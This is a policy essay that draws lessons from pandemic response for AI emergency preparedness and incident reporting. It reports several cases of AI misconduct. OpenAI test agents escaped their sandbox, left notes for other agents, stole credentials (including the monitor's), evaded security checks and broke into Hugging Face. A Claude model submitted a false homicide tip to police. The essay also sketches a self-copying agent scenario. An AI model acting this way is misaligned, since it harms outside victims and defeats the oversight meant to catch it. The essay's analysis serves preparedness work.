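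In Britain, government bodies have responsibility for AI risks, but it is not obvious who would command the response to an emergency. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, explained that the National Risk Register treats AI as a "chronic risk", meaning a medium- to long-term challenge. The science department keeps a separate AI risk register that includes loss of control. When an MP asked how the government coordinates preparedness for loss of control, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that many experts take the possibility seriously and pointed to research by the AI Security Institute. That research is necessary, but it does not settle who would take charge in an emergency.

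The National Cyber Security Centre has a clearer role. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, says it leads Britain's cyber defence. The centre's severity scale goes up to "national cyber emergency", and it classed 204 of the 429 incidents in its 2025 review as nationally significant. This arrangement works well when officials know they are dealing with a cyberattack.

The UK has traditionally used a "lead department" model, in which one department prepares for and handles each type of emergency. Hallett wants to abolish the model for emergencies that affect the whole of society, because one department cannot manage all the effects. The UK Government says it has made significant changes to its crisis structures since her first report. AI emergencies are also harder to assign to one department, because officials may not know for hours what type of emergency they have.

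An AI emergency could also begin inside the expert body. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). To its credit, the institute disclosed the incident and changed its testing rules. But an institute should not direct the response to an emergency that began in its own laboratory, so any plan needs a substitute to lead in that case.

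China has gone further in adding AI to its general emergency system. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a national standards committee drafted an emergency guide for generative AI services in December 2024 and issued the final version in September 2025. Because the guide is for service providers, it helps most while the provider still controls its system.

### What governments have rehearsed

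In June 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held a four-hour tabletop exercise in which government and industry experts talked through an imaginary AI security incident. G7 finance ministers and central bankers also plan tabletop exercises on AI risks, but had not announced a date by mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The British Government Office for Science has produced five AI scenarios, according to Aldane's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). They are for testing long-term policies, so they do not replace practice at handling an emergency.

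*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario, in which participants rehearsed the political decisions by playing the heads of American departments on a National Security Council committee. RAND says the scenarios in the series combine an immediate crisis with a sign of where AI is heading. This is useful practice for the participants, but the exercise starts with the committee already assembled. A government also needs to find out how long it takes to bring the right people together.

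Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI firms have rehearsed for a possible backlash from the public and Washington after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), which cites Axios. It would be more valuable for them to practise containing the attack with the officials they would have to call.

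The broadest survey suggests that governments are better at monitoring AI risks than at responding to them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a China-led study from the World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for monitoring risks, but only around 40% had them for emergency response, recovery and review. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had them for warning one another and holding joint exercises. The assessors could not see secret plans and, like the pandemic indices, mostly scored what governments had announced, so actual preparedness could be better or worse.

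### RAND's recommendations for loss of control

Somani and colleagues found that governments and companies lack a common approach to detecting loss of control over an AI system, raising the alarm and containing the system. Their recommendations cover these three steps in turn.

To improve detection, they want governments to agree with developers on a definition and criteria, and to track computing resources better. Developers and researchers should create more reliable standard tests. For escalation, developers should write clear protocols and train staff to use them regularly. Governments should consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who disclose risks. For containment, developers should prepare fast, flexible measures, and governments should help protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

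The advice on escalation is the most urgent, because officials can waste hours deciding whether an event counts as an emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers graded warning levels that could help. At level 3, similar incidents occur in several real deployments. At level 4, there is also measurable harm and evidence that a system is hiding its strategy. By level 5, corrective measures no longer work. A government could turn these levels into triggers by attaching an action to each. Level 3 might require a call to ministers, and level 4 an order to isolate the affected machines. Waiting for level 5 would repeat the mistake of closing borders after the virus had spread.

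RAND's team assigns tasks to governments, developers and evaluation agencies as groups. Each government still has to name the office responsible wherever the team writes "government stakeholders should", or it may end up with another list of actions like the one from Exercise Alice.

### Copying the American pandemic office

After COVID-19, Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy inside the White House. The office is the president's principal adviser on pandemic preparedness, and its tasks include clarifying which agency does what, advising on international cooperation and running drills. In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, AI policy researcher Akash Wasil proposes adapting these features for AI.

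When Wasil was writing, President Biden had ordered agencies to test AI models for dangerous abilities. The order did not specify what the government should do if a test found one, and left it unclear whether any agency was responsible for loss of control. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a government that tests models still needs to know what to do if it finds a dangerous ability.

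An office like this could keep contact lists and plans up to date, and give the president one person to call. Wasil acknowledges that AI threats are more varied and less well understood than biological ones, so the office's staff would need a wider range of expertise. A more basic weakness is that Congress can't make a president listen to an office it requires by law. American press reports in 2025 described the pandemic office as largely unstaffed, although the law that created it was still in force. A duty to hold public exercises would at least make such neglect easier to see.

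### One day without a clear lead

Suppose that on a Friday evening an American company's agent copies its own model onto servers in Britain that the company does not control. The number of copies then doubles every four hours.

| Hour | Copies | What happens | Where authority is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The company notices the first copy | It could call the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre or American officials, and British law does not oblige it to report the incident |
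| 4 | 2 | The company cancels the agent's passwords, but the copies keep running | Officials have no agreed threshold for waking ministers |
| 8 | 4 | A cloud provider finds copies on machines that also serve a hospital | The provider wants to switch them off, the hospital objects, and nobody clearly has the final say |
| 16 | 16 | Copies appear in Ireland and Singapore | Several British bodies could warn foreign governments, perhaps with conflicting advice |
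| 24 | 64 | A phone network fails, and nobody knows if the agent caused it | The science department might lead on a malfunction, the cyber centre on an attack and the Cabinet Office on a general loss of services |

The number of copies to find doubles with every four hours spent arguing. The last row is the hardest to resolve during the emergency because the choice of leader depends on the cause, which investigators may need days to establish.

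A government could avoid this by naming a temporary leader for the first 24 hours, whatever the cause. In Britain the National Cyber Security Centre is a reasonable candidate, since it already handles national incidents, and the AI Security Institute could advise it. The temporary leader might be the wrong body, but handing over on Saturday evening would do much less harm than having nobody in charge until then.

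The plan should also settle the hospital dispute in advance, for example by requiring the provider to move essential services to other machines before shutting any down, with a fixed time limit. Some proposals go further and match sets of safeguards to levels of danger beforehand. Without legal authority, the leader would still depend on the provider's goodwill. Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* explains that this is why the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants ministers to have emergency powers over AI companies. A minister with those powers would still need someone to call within the first few hours.

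## Detecting a threat and reporting it

The people leading an emergency response can act only on the information they receive. During the pandemic that information was often missing or wrong, because nobody had measured how far the virus had spread or because officials gave a rosier account than the facts supported. The AI incidents of 2026 involved similar failures. OpenAI and Anthropic had evidence in their own records for weeks before anyone who could act on it understood it, and under most reporting laws the deadline to report starts running only after that.

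### Tests that came too late

COVID-19 looks much like flu, so a government can count cases only by testing for the virus. In February 2020 Britain mainly tested people who had been to an affected country or met a known case, so someone who caught the virus on a London bus was unlikely to get a test. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that ministers therefore did not appreciate how far the virus was spreading undetected, and that "misleading assurances" from the health department made this worse. By 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than officials had estimated. The governments in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast relied too much on the UK government to lead, so they were badly placed to catch the mistake.

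More laboratories would have improved the case counts but would not have corrected assurances that the country was well prepared. A minister who hears such assurances has little reason to ask how many cases the tests are missing. One inexpensive remedy is to require officials to estimate undetected cases whenever they report detected ones.

The United States had a test early but could not use it widely. The CDC, its disease control agency, obtained emergency approval for a test on 4 February 2020 and sent kits to state laboratories. Within days, many found that the kit reacted to samples containing no virus. CDC scientists later traced the fault to contamination and a design flaw. Other laboratories could have used their own tests, but the emergency rules required them to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA let state laboratories leave out the faulty component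 on 26 February and relaxed the approval rule three days later.

South Korea also approved its first test on 4 February, but several manufacturers were developing tests there, so a fault in one kit would not have stopped testing. An outbreak of MERS in 2015 had infected 186 people in the country, mostly in hospitals, and legislators afterwards created a fast route for approving tests in an emergency. Officials met manufacturers on 27 January, when the country had four known cases, and promised quick approval for any test that worked. By early March, laboratories could test more than 10,000 people a day. Other countries can create a similar approval route and use more than one supplier, even without South Korea's experience of MERS.

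New Zealand's testing problem came later. A PCR test copies the virus's genetic material until a laboratory can detect it. It is very accurate, which a country pursuing elimination needs in order to trace every case. The royal commission accepted this, in passages that Baker and colleagues quote, but found that demand had overwhelmed the PCR system by early 2022. The government had been slow to approve alternatives and to let firms import tests themselves, so some people could not easily find out whether they needed to stay at home.

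Pooling samples can make a collapse like this more abrupt. Laboratories save work by mixing samples from, say, five people and testing them individually only if the mixture is positive. If 1% of people are infected, 100 people need about 25 tests. If 20% are infected, two-thirds of the mixtures are positive and the same 100 people need about 87. The laboratory loses more than two-thirds of its capacity just as demand rises. An AI company that relies on a few employees to check its monitoring alerts has a similar weakness, since the same employees have many more alerts to check in a bad week.

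### How countries are supposed to warn one another

The International Health Regulations, a treaty in force since 2007, require each country to keep an office that WHO can reach at any hour. Officials assess an unusual health event by asking four questions:

- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
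- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. WHO can also ask a country about an event it has heard about from other sources, and the country then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

WHO learned of the Wuhan cases from a website, asked China about them on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January. The International Health Regulations set no penalty for a late answer, and WHO cannot send investigators into a country that refuses them.

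The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's member states had requested, reviewed the episode in May 2021. It thought WHO could have declared an international emergency at the committee's first meeting on 22 January 2020. But it called February 2020 a "lost month" because most countries waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. An earlier declaration would have given them eight more days, which they might not have used. The panel wanted WHO to have the power to investigate outbreaks on site and to publish information about them without a government's approval.

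Countries agreed to much less. Amendments to the regulations, adopted in June 2024 and in force since September 2025, add a "pandemic emergency" as a higher level of alarm. This would have done little to help the experts who hesitated in January 2020, because they wanted an intermediate level below a full emergency. The United States rejected the amendments, and it left WHO in January 2026.

The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that WHO's members adopted in May 2025, is not in force. It cannot open for signature until countries agree on an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them, and then 60 countries must ratify it. The annex matters for detection because it would reward countries for reporting. Manufacturers that join the scheme would set aside a share of their vaccines, tests and treatments for WHO to distribute.

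At present, a country can suffer economically for reporting a threat. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, as the International Health Regulations require. Within days, many countries had banned flights from southern Africa, and South Africa lost much of its summer tourism. The next government in that position may take longer to assess a threat before reporting it.

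### What AI companies have to report

AI reporting rules differ on what counts as an incident, who hears about it, how quickly, and what they can do next.

| Rule | What counts | Who tells whom | Deadline | What the authorities may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Providers of the most capable models tell the European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code | Demand information, test the model, restrict its sale, impose fines |
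| California's SB 53 | Injury or death from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, some deception of the developer | Frontier developers tell the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Pass the report to other officials; the attorney general can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Large developers tell a new office in the financial services department | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | The attorney general can seek fines |
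| Ortega's proposal | Anything that weakens the developer's case that its model is safe for national security | Providers tell one government agency | 24 hours | Coordinate containment, examine the model, order changes |

The European duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce it only since August 2026. Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code of practice, which gives signatories a more precise way to comply. Signatories have two days to send a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. They then have to update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is over, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

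Under SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, a developer must report an urgent danger to life to whichever authority can respond, such as the police, so it may need to know in advance whom to call. Large developers must also send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These give officials some view of unreleased models, but they are too infrequent to help in an emergency that lasts a weekend.

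Federal law could still override the state rules, which is known as pre-emption. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal law to replace many of them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the California and New York deadlines stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

Federal requirements are less clear, and none of those described here is as firm as a statute with a deadline and a fine. Stan (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, that the White House now requires disclosure. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a directive to AI firms to secure their systems. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies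 have begun adopting a "self-regulatory" safety framework from Trump.

Ortega (2025) makes the 24-hour proposal in *A proposal for an incident regime*, published by Apollo Research. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not create unacceptable risks such as a large cyberattack or loss of control. Each claim would need evidence. The developer would have to report any event that weakens a claim, even if nobody was hurt. For instance, a company that had claimed its model could not help a novice break into a bank would have to report a novice who came close with the model's help.

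Ortega modelled this on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which also cover near misses. The definition adapts to each model, and a weak model would create little paperwork. But developers write the claims, and a company that claims less has less to report, so someone outside the company would have to check that the case is complete.

### OpenAI's agents and the missed alerts

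In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The OpenAI models were taking a cybersecurity test and looking for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds the alert of 27 June.

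| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store | Apparently nobody |
| 26 May | An agent reached the internet through the store | An internal team noticed such access in late May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents moving around the network | On-call staff, who decided the test could continue |
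| 5 July | The security team responded to an outage that the agents had caused | Its leaders did not know about the agents' messages |
| 8 July | Agents got back online after the team had rebuilt the store | Apparently nobody |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI, which linked it to Hugging Face the next day |
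| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |

OpenAI's investigation that uncovered what the agents were doing came 54 days after the first internet access. This was more like Britain's situation in February 2020 than that of a country with no tests. Employees had seen the important facts, but the people running the response in early July didn't have them, so they treated the incident as a fault in one piece of software. After they repaired it, the cybersecurity tests resumed.

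The Next Web quotes OpenAI as saying that "with the benefit of hindsight" some signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight is a weak defence for the June decision because staff had an alert about agents moving around a network without permission, and pausing a test is far less disruptive than closing a country's schools. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs.

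OpenAI's uneven monitoring was part of the problem. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites an employee who said the company carefully monitored agents doing internal work but by default did not monitor models under evaluation in the same way. Yet OpenAI ran its most capable models with reduced safeguards during evaluations. The agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. A second, separate monitor would have been useful for the same reason as South Korea's second test supplier.

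OpenAI has since changed its procedure. Staff will get an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it, according to CyberScoop. This is a proper trigger because the test now stops by default, whereas in June someone had to stop it.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar events. Fortune (2026) reported that the search began on 23 July, covered more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. According to The Decoder, Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July but could not reach one, and the other two had not noticed anything.

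More cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on paid data and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considered these actions much less severe than the earlier break-ins and said their effects were minimal.

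The best-known case involved a police website in Philadelphia. Anthropic had told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out purchases, personal data and anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On 18 July the model landed on a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

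An AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to a spam folder, and nobody investigated it (Wilson, 2026, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*). Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September (Novaknown, 2026, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*). It told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*) and published its report two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

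This AI incident was far from an emergency, but the delay would have been just as long if the form had mattered more. If detectives had believed a false tip, they could have questioned an innocent person, and the company would not have known for 72 days that the tip came from its own test.

### Whether the rules would have helped

None of the rules clearly required a report in either case.

| Rule | Break-in at Hugging Face | False police tip |
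|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Disputed, because the main model was never on sale | Almost certainly no, as it did no serious harm |
| SB 53 | Probably no, though the deception clause is arguable | No |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force, and probably too narrow | Not yet in force, and too minor |
| Ortega's proposal | Unclear, because it covers publicly deployed models | Only if the developer had claimed the model would not do this |

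A break-in at another company seems to fit the European code's definition of a serious cybersecurity breach, but The Next Web argues that the Act's duties begin only when a company places a model on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was apparently already on sale, also took part and copied some private data. The Commission could base a case on Sol's involvement, though it would be odd for the duty to depend on the model that did less of the damage.

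Two of the four categories in California's law don't apply because nobody was injured, and a third doesn't apply because the damage was far from catastrophic. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An outside investigation by the evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that fits the fourth category. Booth reported that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the incident, and quoted Mackenzie Arnold of the think tank LawAI, who thinks the bar for reporting is so high that companies will report "only the most grievous incidents".

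New York nearly had a broader law. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, says the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in, and that the governor signed a narrower one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. Bores is not a neutral source, but a broader law would at least have reduced the weakness that Gomez and colleagues found in the Californian and European rules, which mostly require reports only after harm has occurred.

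Shorter reporting deadlines would have saved little time. If Anthropic had been required to report the police tip within 24 hours of finding it, the police would have heard on 29 September instead of 7 October, saving eight of the 81 days. The same deadline would have brought OpenAI's disclosure forward by about a day. The long delays came before either company recognised what had happened, so a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened them.

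The definition of discovery therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI was prompt if it discovered the problem when its investigation began on 19 July. But an internal team saw agents on the internet in late May, and if that counts as discovery, a 24-hour rule would have put a report in front of officials more than a month before the attack. Legislators could have the 24 hours begin when any employee responsible for testing or security sees a model outside its permitted limits, even if managers haven't heard. Companies would dislike this rule, partly because it would force them to fix their internal communication, but that seems a good reason to adopt it.

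Laws could also require companies to search the records of every test with internet access, perhaps within a week. Anthropic found the three break-ins only because a competitor's embarrassment prompted a search, and according to Booth, it learned of an earlier escape when the model emailed a researcher who was eating lunch in a park. With a mandatory search, the police tip would have been found by the end of July.

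### False alarms and confidentiality

A wider duty would produce more reports, most of them trivial. Anthropic's search found about one break-in for every 47,000 runs. Suppose an automated monitor catches nearly every real break-in but also flags one harmless run in a thousand. In 141,000 runs, it would raise about 141 false alarms and three true ones. An agency that received all of these from every company would soon stop reading them carefully.

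The company should therefore check the alerts first, but OpenAI's staff checked the June alert and made the wrong decision. A reasonable compromise is to sort events by what the model did. The company would report unauthorised access to the internet or to someone else's computers to the government within 24 hours, even if staff thought it harmless. It could report lesser events, such as the police tip, in a monthly list. In either case, it should tell the people affected at once, since a police force needs to know that a tip is false however minor the incident seems to the company.

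Companies have reasons to leave details out of their reports. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding names is sensible while a flaw remains unfixed. But experts told Booth that they could not judge the severity of the Hugging Face break-in without knowing what instructions the agents had or how long they ran. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require firms to publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

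Both needs can be met by giving the government the full record immediately and publishing it once the flaws are fixed. California already exempts incident reports from public records requests, and its emergency office will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. A yearly summary is too slow for other developers, who may be running the same kind of test the same week as the incident.

Companies may also fear that what they disclose will be used against them. In November, California sued OpenAI under its general law on unfair business practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details. OpenAI's disclosures have also led to subpoenas from other authorities. If the allegations are true, the state had good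 reason to sue, but lawsuits like this one can favour companies that never searched their records, as ratings based on incident counts do.

American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and prompt reporting usually protects them from penalties for unintentional violations. AI companies could get similar protection for near misses that they report on time. This protection should not cover harm they caused through recklessness or incidents they hid.

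### Who would warn other countries

No AI treaty requires countries to report threats, as the International Health Regulations do for disease. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics, according to Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. Australia's prime minister raised the breach publicly on 24 September, 98 days later. The website held only aggregate figures, and the government said that no personal information had been accessed. But agents in OpenAI's tests were also learning to get around their restrictions in June, and an early warning from the Australian government might have led OpenAI to look harder.

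Outsiders can also notice what a developer misses. The research lab Transluce found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website. WHO can act on reports from sources other than governments, and an AI alert system should likewise be able to act on reports from outsiders.

The four questions in the health regulations would adapt quite well to AI incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face was unusual, and it had a clear potential to cross borders because the agents took credentials from servers in four regions of the world. Those two answers alone would have required a warning within 24 hours, regardless of the number of victims or whether the model was on sale. The false police tip was unusual but neither serious nor likely to spread, so it would have stayed a domestic matter.

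Until there is a treaty, national cybersecurity agencies are the best channel for warnings, because they already exchange alerts about attacks and have staff on duty at night. They would need to agree that a developer's own AI agent can be the attacker, and that the country where the developer is based gives the first warning. For most frontier models that country is the United States, which has just left the World Health Organization, the body that runs the equivalent system for disease. Other governments would be prudent to require reports directly from any company that sells models to their citizens, even if its headquarters and servers are abroad.

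## Expert advice and the agencies that give it

During the pandemic, ministers relied mainly on scientists to explain what warnings meant. Many scientists did this well, but some of the value of their advice was lost because ministers had not said what they wanted to achieve, listened to only one body, or had no comparable advice on the harm a lockdown would do. The agencies that would advise on an AI emergency could face the same problems. In Britain and the United States, they also need companies' permission to examine the most important models.

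### SAGE and the questions it received

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, or SAGE, has no permanent members. The government's chief scientific adviser calls in experts to suit the emergency, and SAGE gives ministers one agreed summary of the evidence. Patrick Vallance, who held the post at the time, called the first COVID-19 meeting on 22 January 2020, nine days before Britain confirmed its first case. By February 2022 SAGE had met 105 times and more than 350 scientists had contributed, mostly unpaid. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, found its advice consistently good and saw no need for fundamental change.

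The scientific advisers' worst handicap was that ministers did not tell them what the government was aiming for or which measures it would refuse. John Edmunds, a disease modeller, told the inquiry that the modelling group was slow to examine lockdowns in early March because it wasn't clear that such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers lacked a detailed analysis of the policy they were about to adopt, partly because their advisers had tried to guess what ministers would tolerate.

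Many of the questions that did arrive were badly framed. Some required more detail than the data could support, and others were so vague that the scientists had to clarify them first. Departments also bypassed SAGE and sent requests to its subgroups, sometimes with what the engineer Catherine Noakes called "almost impossible timescales". Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer and SAGE's co-chair, thought a central clearing house would have helped. The advisers rarely learned what ministers had done with their answers, which made it hard to improve later answers.

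SAGE also drew on too narrow a group of experts at first, because Vallance and Whitty mostly invited people they knew. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, said experts from two London institutions dominated the modelling group, which made its advice less robust. Hallett wants a register of experts that anyone qualified can apply to join. The UK Government replied that it already keeps a register and would improve its selection process during 2026, but that open calls for applicants are a longer-term ambition. It worries that a huge register would be unusable in a crisis. That concern is reasonable, but a yearly call in a few neglected disciplines would not make the register that large.

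The scientists disagreed about SAGE's habit of reporting a single consensus. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, thought that leaving out minority views gave ministers too few options. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, argued that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which one to believe and end up relying on one person's view. Van-Tam's argument seems stronger, but SAGE could have answered much of Woolhouse's objection by always stating how confident it was. It did so only occasionally, which Whitty regretted. Hallett wants future minutes to give confidence levels, explain the main uncertainties and set out a range of options.

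Ministers could misunderstand even clear advice. In July 2020 Vallance noted privately that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Ministers also mistook scenarios, which explore what would happen under certain assumptions, for forecasts. That autumn they used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown, and the press then attacked the modellers when the "predictions" did not come true. Hallett recommends a short training course that officials could give ministers at the start of an emergency. A version for AI emergencies would need to cover doubling times too, and what a model's test results can and cannot rule out.

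GO-Science (2024), the government office that supports SAGE, argued to the inquiry that the later, better-informed advice holds more useful lessons than the shortcomings of the first weeks. That may be true for a two-year pandemic, but many AI emergencies would be over before advisers reached that later stage, so the confused first weeks are more relevant here.

### Relying on one agency

Sweden's ministers had a clear source of advice but relied on it too much. The country's COVID-19 commission found that until late autumn 2020, ministers accepted the Public Health Agency's assessments largely without criticism. The agency's director-general alone was ultimately responsible for those assessments. The agency also had to weigh disease control against other effects on public health before it gave advice, so one official had already settled many of the trade-offs before ministers saw a recommendation.

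The agency had already chosen its overall approach when it appointed an outside advisory group on 17 April 2020, and the group met too rarely to make full use of its members. In July ministers accepted three scenarios meant to cover a whole year. At a meeting on 8 October they saw information suggesting a worse situation than the agency's "worst-case scenario", but they did not ask for regular updates until late November.

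The commission accepted that a government cannot settle scientific disputes. But ministers can find out whether a dispute exists by getting a second opinion. Even if they follow the first opinion, they will have a better idea of how much they are risking on one judgement.

Northern Ireland depended on even fewer people. Ian Young, the health department's chief scientific adviser, was on sick leave from 12 February to 23 March 2020. The region had no scientific advisory group of its own until he set one up on 27 April. The chief medical officer, who briefed ministers across the government, also had policy responsibilities inside the health department. Hallett wants that post to become independent. An AI agency in which only one person understands a particular kind of model is similarly vulnerable to that person's absence and should train a deputy.

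### Advice on costs and trade-offs

SAGE did not cover economics, and the British government set up no equivalent body that did. Clare Lombardelli, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the inquiry that the Treasury had no estimate of how jobs or economic activity would fare with a lockdown or without one, because it thought there were too many unknowns. This is a fair reason to avoid precise forecasts, but in September 2020 a briefing paper advised the chancellor to "push back strongly" against a short lockdown. It described the economic effects as "catastrophic" but did not analyse how rising infections would affect the economy without a lockdown.

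New Zealand had a similar gap. The royal commission's recommendations, which Baker and colleagues reproduce, include a strategic unit that would make sure epidemiologists can start modelling quickly and improve estimates of how restrictions affect health, the economy, society and education. The unit would also give ministers live data on the actual effects and develop a framework that makes trade-offs visible. According to RNZ, the commission also thought officials should have considered several scenarios in advance, such as a new variant or an uncontainable outbreak, and the trade-offs each would bring.

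Lorgelly (2026), in *Covid lessons point to need for better modelling*, argues for models that combine the disease and the economy. Separate models often use different assumptions, which leaves ministers with conflicting advice. A combined model can also capture feedback, for example when a scheme to support businesses brings people together and speeds up infection. But it would still need good assumptions about behaviour, which SAGE's modellers said they could rarely predict. Its main benefit might be that epidemiologists and economists would have to agree on their assumptions before they talk to ministers.

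An AI emergency needs a simpler version of the same framework. Officials could prepare a one-page form that compares leaving a model running, restricting it and shutting it down. For each option, the form would list the harm expected over the next day, the services that would stop, how easily the government could reverse the decision, and how confident the advisers are. Hospitals and banks could supply the figures on lost services well in advance.

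### Publishing the advice

Between 17 March and 17 April 2020, British ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of their 30 press conferences. The government released the first papers from SAGE, its scientific advisory group for emergencies, on 20 March but did not publish the minutes until 29 May, so hardly anyone outside government could check what that science was. The secrecy led David King, a former chief scientific adviser, to set up a rival group, Independent SAGE. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser at the time, later regretted the phrase because it blurred the distinction between advice and policy, which also made it harder to hold ministers responsible for their choices.

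Keeping scientific advice secret can weaken public trust and, more immediately, stops outside scientists from correcting mistakes in it. Whitty thought advice should be published by default but worried about naming advisers, many of whom received abuse. The UK Government now says it will try to publish SAGE papers as soon as practicable, though the government of the day could still withhold advice whose publication might cause harm.

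1News' *Govt accepts most Covid inquiry recommendations* (2026) reports a firmer promise from New Zealand's government, which says that in a future pandemic it will publish the advice behind any major decision affecting people's rights within five working days. It accepted 21 of the royal commission's 63 recommendations in full, 36 in principle and six in part. The New Zealand Government's *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026) adds that the health ministry now thinks the commission was wrong to find that former ministers had not received fuller advice on vaccine mandates for young people. If the ministry is right, even a royal commission had trouble establishing what advice ministers received, which is a good argument for publishing it at the time.

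Basseal and Marais (2024) say in *Australia's COVID inquiry shows why a permanent 'centre for disease control'* that the models behind important Australian decisions were closed to outside scrutiny and that the states exchanged data poorly. The government committed 251 million Australian dollars to a national Centre for Disease Control, which opened as a statutory agency on 1 January 2026. A later government would need Parliament's agreement to abolish it, which gives it some protection from being replaced during a crisis, as Britain's Public Health England was in the middle of the pandemic. But a statutory agency can still keep its models closed, so the centre will have to publish them to fix the lack of scrutiny that Basseal and Marais describe.

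### How RECOVERY found treatments that worked

In March 2020 nobody knew which drugs helped COVID-19 patients, and committees could not find out through discussion alone. RECOVERY, a trial led by Peter Horby and Martin Landray at the University of Oxford, was the most successful British effort to produce the missing evidence. The team drafted its plan on 10 March and enrolled the first patient nine days later. More than 170 hospitals took part in the first few months.

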